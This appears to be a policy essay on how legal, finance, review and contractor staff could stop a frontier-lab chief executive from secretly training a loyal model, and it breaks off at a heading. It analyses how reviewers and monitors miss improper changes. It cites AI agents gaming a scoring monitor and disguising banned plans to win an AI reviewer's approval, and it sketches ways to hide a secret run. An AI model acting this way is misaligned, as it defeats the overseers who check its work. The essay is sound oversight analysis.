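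The July 2026 policy goes much further, at least as a recommendation. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, a lab should be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use its systems to help cause a catastrophe. It says this will probably require controls on staff "up to and including the company’s CEO" and on the most privileged technical employees. The lab would have to account for people altering models without authorization, and for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, like the model OpenBrain's chief executive uses.

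Anthropic presents this recommendation as a standard for the whole industry and says it can't commit to meeting it alone. It applies when AI could replace all of a lab's researchers at a competitive cost, or when the pace of progress has roughly doubled for reasons that probably include automation. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic in October 2026 was already close to meeting the second condition.

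Regardless of what its competitors do, Anthropic plans to have AI analyze logs for concerning behavior by insiders, with no exemption for executives. This could be a serious check, since software can examine a chief executive's account as easily as anyone else's and, unlike an employee, has no career at risk. But the policy doesn't specify who would receive an alert about the chief executive or who could switch the analysis off. If he can dismiss either person, he is in much the same position as the chief executive of OpenBrain, who needed only a few people to do as he asked.

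## Legal and finance staff

AI systems can already draft a contract, reconcile a ledger and prepare much of a securities filing. Once a lab has automated its research, they may do nearly all of its legal and accounting work too. The law would still require a few people to sign the results and answer for them, so these jobs can remain after AI takes over most of their tasks. But the people in them know far more about a lab's money than about what its computers are doing.

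### Who has to sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. As codified in the U.S. Code (2010), it requires a public company's chief executive and chief finance officer each to certify that they have reviewed every annual and quarterly report and that, as far as they know, it contains no misleading omissions or untrue statements of material fact (facts a reasonable investor would care about). They must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, by managers or by others with a significant role in the company's financial controls. The U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* also requires both officers to state in writing that the report fully complies with the reporting law, and makes it a crime to knowingly sign a false statement.

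One of these two signers is the chief executive, so the rule guarantees only one other person who might object, and at most companies the chief executive chose that person. A finance chief who refuses to sign causes immediate trouble, because the company can't properly file its report without a certification from whoever holds the post. Leadership can appoint a replacement overnight, but a listed company has to announce the change within four business days, and investors will ask why.

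Officers might use the phrase "as far as they know" as a reason to avoid finding things out. To prevent this, the act also makes the signers responsible for internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's records accurate and stop people from spending its money without authority. For example, the employee who approves a payment shouldn't also be able to change the supplier's bank details. Management has to assess these controls every year, and at large listed companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on them. The SEC can also bar an individual accountant from practicing before it for intentional or reckless violations of professional standards.

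A lab could meet these requirements with two officers, an outside audit firm, a committee of directors and a few lawyers, while AI systems kept the books. That would remove some potential witnesses, because today several accountants often handle a false entry, and any of them may object to it or remember it later.

### Lawyers who must report upward

A company's lawyer represents the company, even though the chief executive usually gives the instructions. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023), a model rule that most states follow in some form, requires a lawyer dealing with an executive whose interests conflict with the company's to explain that the company is the client.

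States adopt their own versions. The Missouri Supreme Court's *Organization as Client* (1985) requires a company's lawyer to act if they know that an officer is violating, or intends to violate, a legal obligation to the company or a law whose breach the company might have to answer for, and that the violation is likely to injure the company substantially. If necessary, the lawyer takes the matter to the highest authority that can act for the company, which the D.C. Bar says will ordinarily be the board. Under the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*, a lawyer dismissed for reporting must still make sure that the highest authority learns of the dismissal. Leadership could replace the lawyer in a day, but doing so would give the board a reason to ask questions.

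Lawyers who handle a company's dealings with the SEC have a stricter duty under the SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003). They don't need to know that a violation has occurred, only to have credible evidence of one. The steps are:

1. The lawyer reports the evidence to the chief legal officer, or to the chief legal officer and the chief executive together.
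2. The chief legal officer looks into it.
3. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer goes to the audit committee, to other independent directors or to the full board.
4. A lawyer who reasonably believes that the first step would be futile can go straight to the directors.

Covered violations include material breaches of an executive's duty to the company as well as breaches of securities law. A chief executive who secretly used the company's computers to build a model loyal to himself would very probably be breaching that duty, so a covered lawyer with evidence of the plan would have to report it. But the lawyer who notices something odd could be one who only negotiates data center leases and may not count as practicing before the SEC.

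### Which duties start with a stock listing

Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and its shares began trading on November 19 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, had gone public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Google's parent company and Meta have been publicly traded for many years.

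OpenAI is still private. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes OpenAI's June 8 statement that it had submitted a confidential draft IPO filing. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026). By December 1 the listing was expected in the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

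| Duty | When it begins | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers report up under state ethics rules | As soon as a company has a lawyer | In force | In force |
| Lawyers report evidence of violations under the SEC's rule | When the company files a registration statement | Since October 2026 | Probably not yet, since a confidential draft generally isn't a filing |
| Chief executive and finance chief certify reports | With the first annual or quarterly report | Probably early 2027 | After listing |
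| Management and auditor report on internal controls | Usually with the second annual report | Probably early 2028 | After listing |

If Anthropic has an automated researcher by March 2028, OpenAI's target date for its own, it could automate most of its research before an outside auditor has published an opinion on its internal controls (last row).

Private companies have auditors because investors and lenders usually insist on them. OpenAI has audited accounts for 2025, although *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) notes that the public learned of them through a journalist, not an SEC filing. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime at private companies as well as listed ones.

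A stock market listing makes more information public, though slowly. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found that Anthropic's table of contractual obligations was blank in its first confidential submission, five confidential amendments and the public filing of October 26. An amendment a week later gave the total as $895.4 billion. It isn't known whether the SEC had asked for the figure.

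Reporting to the board helps only if the directors will act against the chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A lawyer with evidence against the chief executive would therefore report to a board that includes him and his sister, but most of its members don't owe him their seats. That is a better position than at many companies with controlling founders.

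### Duties in frontier-AI rules

Securities law protects investors, so it covers AI safety only where a failure would matter to them. Rules written for frontier AI can give lawyers and auditors a more direct reason to ask about training runs. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A lawyer will probably make or review the lab's decision about whether an event counts as an incident. The lawyer then has a reason to ask what happened, and a chief executive can't easily dismiss the question.

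Illinois has its own frontier-AI measure, SB 315. How well any state audit duty restrains a lab's leadership depends on the audit's scope and on who appoints the auditor. An auditor who checks that a lab followed its published safety plan may never ask about a model missing from the plan. One who can see every large training run is much more likely to find a secret project. As with outside evaluators, the auditor will be less independent if the chief executive chooses them. Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with this problem in finance by having a listed company's audit committee choose the auditor.

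On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A lab's lawyer could still remind a reluctant chief executive of his promise, and could warn of legal liability if the company had repeated that promise to investors, because a listed company that falsely claims to have an independent safety auditor may be misleading its shareholders.

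### A secret training run in the accounts

Finance staff see much of what a lab pays for. A chief executive who rented outside servers through an unfamiliar company would need a contract, an approval and a new supplier in the payment system. An unexplained bonus to an engineer would go through payroll. Finance staff would have much less to find if the chief executive used the lab's own computers.

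A secret run on 10,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 7.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $14.4 million at $2 an hour. By late 2026 that price was too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual rentals of Nvidia's H100 chip in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 for the newer B200 in late November. These are rough guides, since a lab with a multi-year contract may pay quite different prices.

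Anthropic's computing bill is far larger than all of these sums. The company spent $7.3 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Its computing and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* At that rate, they would reach $17.9 billion for the year.

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run | Share of 2025 bill | Share of a year's bill at the early 2026 rate |
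|---|---|---|---|
| $2 (assumed) | $14.4 million | 0.20% | 0.08% |
| $2.74 (H100, actual rentals) | $19.7 million | 0.27% | 0.11% |
| $3.53 (H100, advertised) | $25.4 million | 0.35% | 0.14% |
| $9.52 (B200, implied) | $68.5 million | 0.94% | 0.38% |

The bill is still growing fast. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI division alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, according to the company's filing, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The run at $2.74 an hour would cost less than five hours of those payments. National Law Review notes that the company's $895.4 billion total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion it expects to pay under arrangements without fixed commitments. The $25 billion between the low and high ends of that estimate would pay for more than a thousand such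 runs.

An accountant would probably notice even less than these percentages suggest, because the run might not add anything to the bill. The Journal reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage," so diverting machines it already rents from them wouldn't change the invoices. Other teams would do less research that month, but accountants would still correctly record the machines as research computing.

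An outside auditor is unlikely to do better. Auditors concentrate on errors large enough to matter to investors, and a common rule of thumb sets that threshold at about half a percent of revenue. Anthropic had $33.24 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal, so its threshold would be about $166 million, more than twice the cost of the most expensive run in the table. Auditors should treat a much smaller sum as important if it hides an unlawful act by management, but they first need some sign of the act.

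Usage records would give finance staff a better chance of detecting the secret run. If every job had a named owner and a project code, they could add up the GPU-hours charged to projects and compare the total with the hours available. A lab with 500,000 GPUs (an invented figure) has 360 million GPU-hours a month, so the secret run would leave a gap of 7.2 million hours, or 2%. That is noticeable but easy to explain away as downtime from hardware failures. The chief executive could also close the gap by charging the run to a real project. To catch that, the accountant would have to ask the project's manager whether the team had really used the extra hours, and know enough about the work to understand the answer.

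### Who finds corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew their cases largely from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and traced who had first exposed each of the rest. People whose job was to watch the company, such as investors, auditors and the SEC, exposed fewer frauds than one might expect. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many, and employees found more than auditors did, although no one group found most of them. They attribute this pattern to who had access to information and who stood to gain from revealing it. Money, for instance, helped explain why employees came forward.

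This gives some support to the view that ordinary staff can be a check, but the study can't show how often they fail because it includes only frauds that somebody discovered. It also covers companies with many thousands of employees, and an automated lab would have far fewer potential witnesses.

Internal auditors at WorldCom, a US telephone company, found an accounting fraud. The company paid other networks to carry its calls, and its accountants had been recording billions of dollars of these ordinary expenses as long-term investments, which made its profits look larger. In the spring of 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, began examining the investments. Her team had obtained wide access to the accounting system and found large transfers with no supporting documents. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked her to put off the audit. She reported to Sullivan on daily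 matters but also to the board's audit committee, and in June she took the evidence to the committee's chairman. Within about two weeks the board dismissed Sullivan and the company announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion. The total later rose to about $11 billion. A jury convicted the former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, in 2005.

Several accountants had known for more than a year that the entries were wrong. Two considered resigning when they were first told to make them, but stayed and complied. The people closest to the evidence gave in to pressure, while Cooper had independent access to the records and a director who would listen. But the accountants later mattered as witnesses, and one testified at Ebbers' trial. An AI system that had posted the same entries might leave a complete log, or one that the finance chief had ordered it to alter.

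WorldCom's fraud was also much easier for accountants to detect than a secret training run would be. Its purpose was to change the published accounts, so the proof had to be in the ledger, whereas a leader could divert the lab's computers without falsifying the accounts.

### When loyalty to the client gets in the way

Lawyers may learn of an improper plan before accountants do, because executives ask them in advance whether something is legal. They also read contracts with unusual terms, prepare board papers and investigate complaints. To prepare a stock listing, they question staff across the company. Anthropic's filing warns investors about insiders who might steal the company's secrets and about hard-to-detect flaws that one model could pass to the next, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers had to ask somebody how real those risks were before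 describing them.

Executives talk this freely only because lawyers keep secrets. If lawyers went to a regulator at the first suspicion, a chief executive with doubtful plans would stop consulting them and lose the advice that might have changed his mind. This is a good argument against requiring lawyers to report everything to outsiders. It is a much weaker argument against reporting to the board, since the board acts for the client and the secret stays within the company. It will also weaken as AI improves, because a leader who can get competent legal advice from an obedient model doesn't need to confide in a lawyer, even one who keeps secrets.

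If the board fails to deal with a clear violation of law, the American Bar Association's model rule, which Matthews and Rossi (2026) reproduce in *Materials for PLR Presentation*, says the lawyer may reveal confidential information when this is necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organization. The D.C. Bar doesn't give lawyers this permission. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters, forbids lawyers to reveal the company's confidences in these circumstances. The SEC's rule lets covered lawyers go to the agency to prevent a serious violation that would harm the company or its investors, but lawyers have long disputed how far it overrides California's confidentiality rule.

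These provisions allow lawyers to speak in some cases but don't require them to. The model rule also counts only injury to the company, so it might not cover a plan that made the lab richer while giving its chief executive improper influence over a government, even if the plan harmed everyone else. Lawyers can usually break a confidence to prevent deaths or serious physical injuries, but few would be sure in time that such a plan met that test.

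The duty to report upward is therefore the more dependable part of a lawyer's role as a check. A lab could strengthen it cheaply by applying the SEC's lower threshold for reporting to all its lawyers, including those who only negotiate leases, and by giving each of them a named independent director to call. If the directors fail to act, finance staff and engineers are better placed to report outside the lab, because they don't owe a lawyer's professional duty of confidentiality. They usually sign confidentiality agreements, however, so they need whistleblower protection.

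When an engineer takes a suspicion to the legal department, the lawyer she talks to represents the company, not her. The company can decide to keep their conversation secret, but that secrecy doesn't cover the underlying facts. If she saw an unlisted training job before she spoke to the lawyer, she can still tell a regulator that she saw it.

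## People who check AI-produced results

Unlike technicians and accountants, the people who check what AI systems produce see the work itself, so they are the remaining staff most likely to recognize a doctored training run. But they can read only a small part of the output, and somebody else often decides which part. Many of them also judge only whether the work is correct, and AI systems can carry out an improper order without making a mistake.

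### Correct work that shouldn't happen

Reviewers at an automated lab would check code changes, experimental findings, model safety tests, and proposals for the next training run. In each case they could ask whether the work is correct or whether the lab should do it at all.

| What the reviewer sees | Is it right? | Should the lab do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | Does it do what its description says? | Who wants this change, and why? |
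| Experimental finding | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Was the question worth the computing power? |
| Safety evaluation | Does the test measure the danger in question? | Is the model safe enough to release? |
| Proposal for a training run | Will the run work as planned? | Should anyone build a model with these aims? |

Suppose a chief executive wants the next model to favor him, and his AI systems submit a change that adds 3,000 documents to its training data. If the change adds exactly those documents and nothing crashes, a reviewer who checks only for correctness should approve it. She could stop it only if she asked why the documents were there and had the authority to hold the change until somebody answered.

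People may keep answering the second kind of question for longer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Writing code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what a safety test implies about a model's future behavior is fuzzy, and human judgment about it may be systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, expect AI agents to take over more and more of the fuzzy tasks too. People would then evaluate finished research, set broad directions and allocate resources, much as a funding body does.

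A funder has real power because it can refuse to pay. But funders mostly read reports rather than watch the experiments, and a lab's leaders may allocate computing power themselves.

### Approvals without comment

The best evidence on what happens to code review when AI writes most of the code comes from outside the frontier labs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into the company's shared code). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

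The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold because the company had also grown, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
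| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes with no human involved.

He and colleagues regard the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show how hard the code will be to maintain.

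Merge and reversal rates would miss deliberate abuse even more easily. Developers reverse a change when it breaks something, but a secret loyalty would cause no fault that they would notice. A lab could have excellent rates while its reviewers approved every improper change they received.

### Telling good research from bad

Experimental findings take longer to judge than code, because a program can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they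 were conference submissions.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model use. One paper tested a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap." When the team repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the failures recurred.

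Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Labs have since released stronger models, so the result is a poor guide to how long AI research will remain this weak.

It is a better guide to what good checking requires. These reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they could tell a bad answer from a good one. Few people at an automated lab would have done comparable work recently. Reviewers without that background are much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues recount that when two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

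Reviewers also can no longer treat polished writing as a sign of months of effort, because AI now produces it on demand, as Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing*. Kostakos therefore proposes that reviewers mostly disregard the text. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agents' dense prose was a warning sign, but a better model would presumably write more clearly without necessarily doing better research.

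Bowkis and colleagues give two further reasons why people may miss an AI system's errors. A system trained to win human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining mistakes are ones people tend to miss. The system may also make mistakes unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py," which would reveal to the model under test that it is being watched for scheming. Their case rests mainly on argument, and nobody has yet measured how much worse reviewers are at catching such errors.

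When an output is too hard to judge, a lab can look at how its AI systems produced it. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats evaluating the output and evaluating the process as separate approaches. Like security staff, reviewers may learn more from a record of who asked for the 3,000 extra documents than from the documents themselves.

### AI systems that do safety research

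People have less to add when a problem has a good test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five AI agents to work on ten known faults in models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained a small model with it for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours.

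For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

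The comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from failed attempts, which the researchers could not, and because their result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the best ones.

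Whoever chooses the tests would have a lot of influence. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. An AI system guided by an audit can therefore already do a good part of the work of shaping its successor's behavior. If a chief executive could secretly edit the audit, he could change how the successor behaved without touching the research.

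Monitoring software also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan so that the AI system reviewing it would approve it. The true number could be higher because the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues say these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

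### The pull of a machine's answer

Reviewers often see an AI system's opinion before they form their own. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested the effect of this on 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so expertise helped, but they were still wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

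People in a different setting said they were harder to sway. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference that added an AI review to the human ones. About half of those surveyed agreed that the AI review had missed points a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. These are self-reports, though, and the radiologists might also have said they were hard to sway. Conference reviewers also have weeks to think and other human reviews to compare.

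A lab's reviewers would probably be somewhere in between. They can run code and ask questions, which a radiologist looking at a single image can't do, but they always have more results waiting. Lermen expects them to become complacent. People double-check less after the first few rounds turn out to be correct, as researchers have long observed with other kinds of automation. A leader who wanted to get something past the reviewers might therefore submit only honest work for the first several months.

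### More than anyone can read

Lermen estimates that an automated lab would write about ten thousand times more than its people could read. The calculation assumes 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or roughly a trillion a day in total. A thousand researchers reading full time, 40 hours a week at 250 words a minute, would get through about 100 million words a day. If computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, the ratio would grow to about a million by 2030.

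People would then depend on AI systems to summarize the work, and each summary would have to leave out nearly everything. The systems writing the summaries would also have to be trustworthy, which is one of the research's goals. Lermen thinks automation will speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because capabilities are easier to score. If so, the difficulty of overseeing the models will grow faster than the ability to oversee them.

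The calculation probably overstates the difficulty, because reviewers don't need to read everything. Most of those trillion tokens would be rough work that no one uses. To restrain a leader, people mainly need to see the decisions that affect the next model, such as what goes into its training data and what its training rewards. There may be thousands of those decisions a month, still more than a small team can examine properly, so whether the team can restrain a leader depends on which ones it reads.

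### What a small sample catches

If people review a random 2% of all changes and catch half of the improper ones they see, each improper change has a 1% chance of being caught. Assuming these chances are independent, a plot that needs ten improper changes has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of going undetected. The chance is 99% for a plot that needs one change and about 37% for a plot that needs a hundred.

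Reviewers can catch many more improper changes in the same amount of time if they focus on risky ones. Suppose the lab makes 10,000 changes a month, ten of them improper, and its staff have time to review 200. Software labels 500 changes as risky because, for example, they touch training data or monitoring, and these include eight of the ten improper changes. If the staff review only risky changes, they read 40% of them. If they notice half of the improper changes they read, they have a 20% chance of catching each of the eight. The chance that all ten get through falls to 0.8^8, or 17%.

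But this gives power to whoever controls the labels. If a leader can get all ten changes labeled as routine, reviewers who read only the changes labeled risky won't see any of them.

| How reviewers use their 200 reviews | Eight of the ten labeled risky | All ten labeled routine |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all changes | 90% get through | 90% get through |
| All on risky changes | 17% | 100% |
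| 150 on risky changes, 50 on routine ones | 27% | 97% |

Keeping 50 reviews for routine changes protects only slightly against false labels. A better safeguard would be for someone outside leadership's control to set the labeling rules and for people to check a sample of the labels, which takes less time than a full review.

The lab could also reduce the number of ways to alter a model. If only 200 changes a month could affect the final training data, reviewers could read every one. If they missed each improper change half the time, ten improper changes would all get through about once in a thousand attempts (0.5^10).

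That last figure depends heavily on reviewers catching or missing each change independently. If all ten changes use the same trick, and reviewers have a 50% chance of recognizing it, all ten get through half the time, even when people read every one.

The same arithmetic can roughly estimate how much protection the software company lost. The share of reviews with comments fell from 39% to 21%. If only reviewers who write comments catch anything, and they catch half of the improper changes they see, the chance that ten improper changes would all get through rose from 11% to 33%.

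Catching one change may be enough, because staff can then review everything else from the same source. This works only if the reviewer can see who made the change and is allowed to look at the rest of that source's work.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In some fields a computer can do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, by people or AI systems, so that a program can verify every step. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that the correctness of its model's attempts at ten research problems was hard to establish without expert review. By August the company was publishing results with machine-checked proofs. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model that had found the solutions, and the model then translated each argument into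 Lean. Lean users write "sorry" where they have skipped a step, and Quartz (2026) reported that these ten proofs contained no "sorry".

The release of October 6 was far larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported, citing Retraction Watch.

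Nobody has to read a finished Lean proof line by line to know that its conclusion follows from its assumptions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and matters. They may also want to understand it. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays a senior academic's account of trying to read one manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He said he would have rejected it at once if a journal had asked him to review it.

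Formal proof has a great advantage as a check on leadership, because anyone with the file can run the proof checker Lean on their own computer. The lab's chief executive can't pressure the program or replace it with one that gives the result they want. But most of what a lab's reviewers need to know has no formal statement. For example, nobody can yet define in Lean what it means for a model to have no secret loyalty, so nobody can use Lean to prove that a model has none.

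However, computers can reliably check some simpler facts, such as whether the code that ran is the code a reviewer approved, or whether the weights in a data center are the ones that evaluators tested. Chen and colleagues built such a rule into their experiment. Approval applied only to the exact code that the AI monitor had read, so any edit canceled it, and the scoring program rejected unapproved methods. This kind of rule doesn't ensure that the approval was wise, but it would prevent a leader from showing reviewers one version and running another, provided he couldn't alter the program that enforced it.

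### A veto or an opinion

Reviewers with a veto can stop the work themselves. Those who only give advice need somebody else to act on it.

The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment only gave advice. They never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of self-review, but the agents narrowed their claims, added caveats and submitted the papers anyway. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an agent could not get a score without approval. A lab could give people either kind of role under the same job title.

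OpenAI asked a group of outside mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, for advice before its October release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed the findings. OpenAI didn't need the group's endorsement to publish. That arrangement was reasonable for mathematics, where a wrong proof does little harm and others can correct it later, but it would be a poor one for a training run that might produce a model loyal to one person.

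A veto can also be weak in practice. A reviewer with hundreds of changes in her queue may not have time to find a reason to refuse any of them, and if she does refuse one, leadership can send it to a colleague. A veto is harder to bypass if the system records the refusal and prevents anyone from resubmitting the change to another reviewer, or if the change needs more than one person's approval.

Advice can sometimes restrain a leader more than such a veto. If a reviewer's written objection goes automatically to a director, the leader has to explain why he went ahead. Even if the director does nothing, the objection remains as evidence for a regulator or a court.

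### Who chooses what people see

Reviewers can't veto or advise on work they never see. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 mathematical problems and published the results the company considered significant enough, so mathematicians could examine only those. Kirgis and colleagues similarly complain that developers can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest.

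At an automated lab, an AI system would probably read results first and decide what to pass on to people. It would catch some real faults that people would miss. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and found that 81.8% of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers were correct.

The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped much more than the people's did. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel had criticized, but made only about half of the panel's specific criticisms. A second or third AI reviewer therefore adds less than another person would, especially if it is a copy of the first.

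A first reader can also find a serious fault without marking it as serious. In the NeurIPS experiment, the AI reviews included many of the problems that led the human experts to reject the papers, but listed them among minor complaints as if they were equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. A chief executive who could choose the lab's AI reviewer might deliberately choose a lenient one.

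The lab can limit these dangers by letting people open the original work behind any summary and by having them read a random sample of what the AI reader passed as harmless. To measure how good its reviewers are, the lab could also have someone independent of leadership occasionally insert a harmless test change that looks like an attempt to plant a loyalty, and record whether anyone objects. If reviewers catch only five out of fifty, their true catch rate is probably nearer 10% than 50%. At a 10% catch rate, ten improper changes would all get through about 35% of the time, even if reviewers read every change.

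## Contractors and outside operators

Many of the people who test a lab's models, repair its machines or guard its buildings work for other companies. The lab's chief executive can't promote or dismiss them, and their employer can refuse to serve the lab. But they usually know less about the lab than its own staff, and the chief executive can remove all of them at once by ending a contract.

### Who works for whom

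Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. The technicians and guards at rented sites normally work for the cloud company, its landlord or a contractor for one of them. Engineers from the hardware makers do some of the repairs. IBM has said they handle many of the failures in its clusters.

Labs also hire outsiders to work on their models. A small number of vendors help Anthropic develop its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests how well models can hack. Anthropic describes it as one of its third-party evaluation partners, and Meta and Google have used it too.

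GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, does much of Google's rating work, in which people grade and rewrite a model's answers. Google doesn't publish how many contract workers are on its AI products, but a union organizer quoted in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) estimates that there may be as many as 12,000, spread across seven to ten contractors. GlobalLogic hires some of its raters through staffing agencies, so there are two companies between these raters and Google.

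Once AI systems do a lab's research, contractors may make up a larger share of the remaining workers, because companies outsource guarding, repairs and rating much more readily than research.

### How Microsoft cut off a customer

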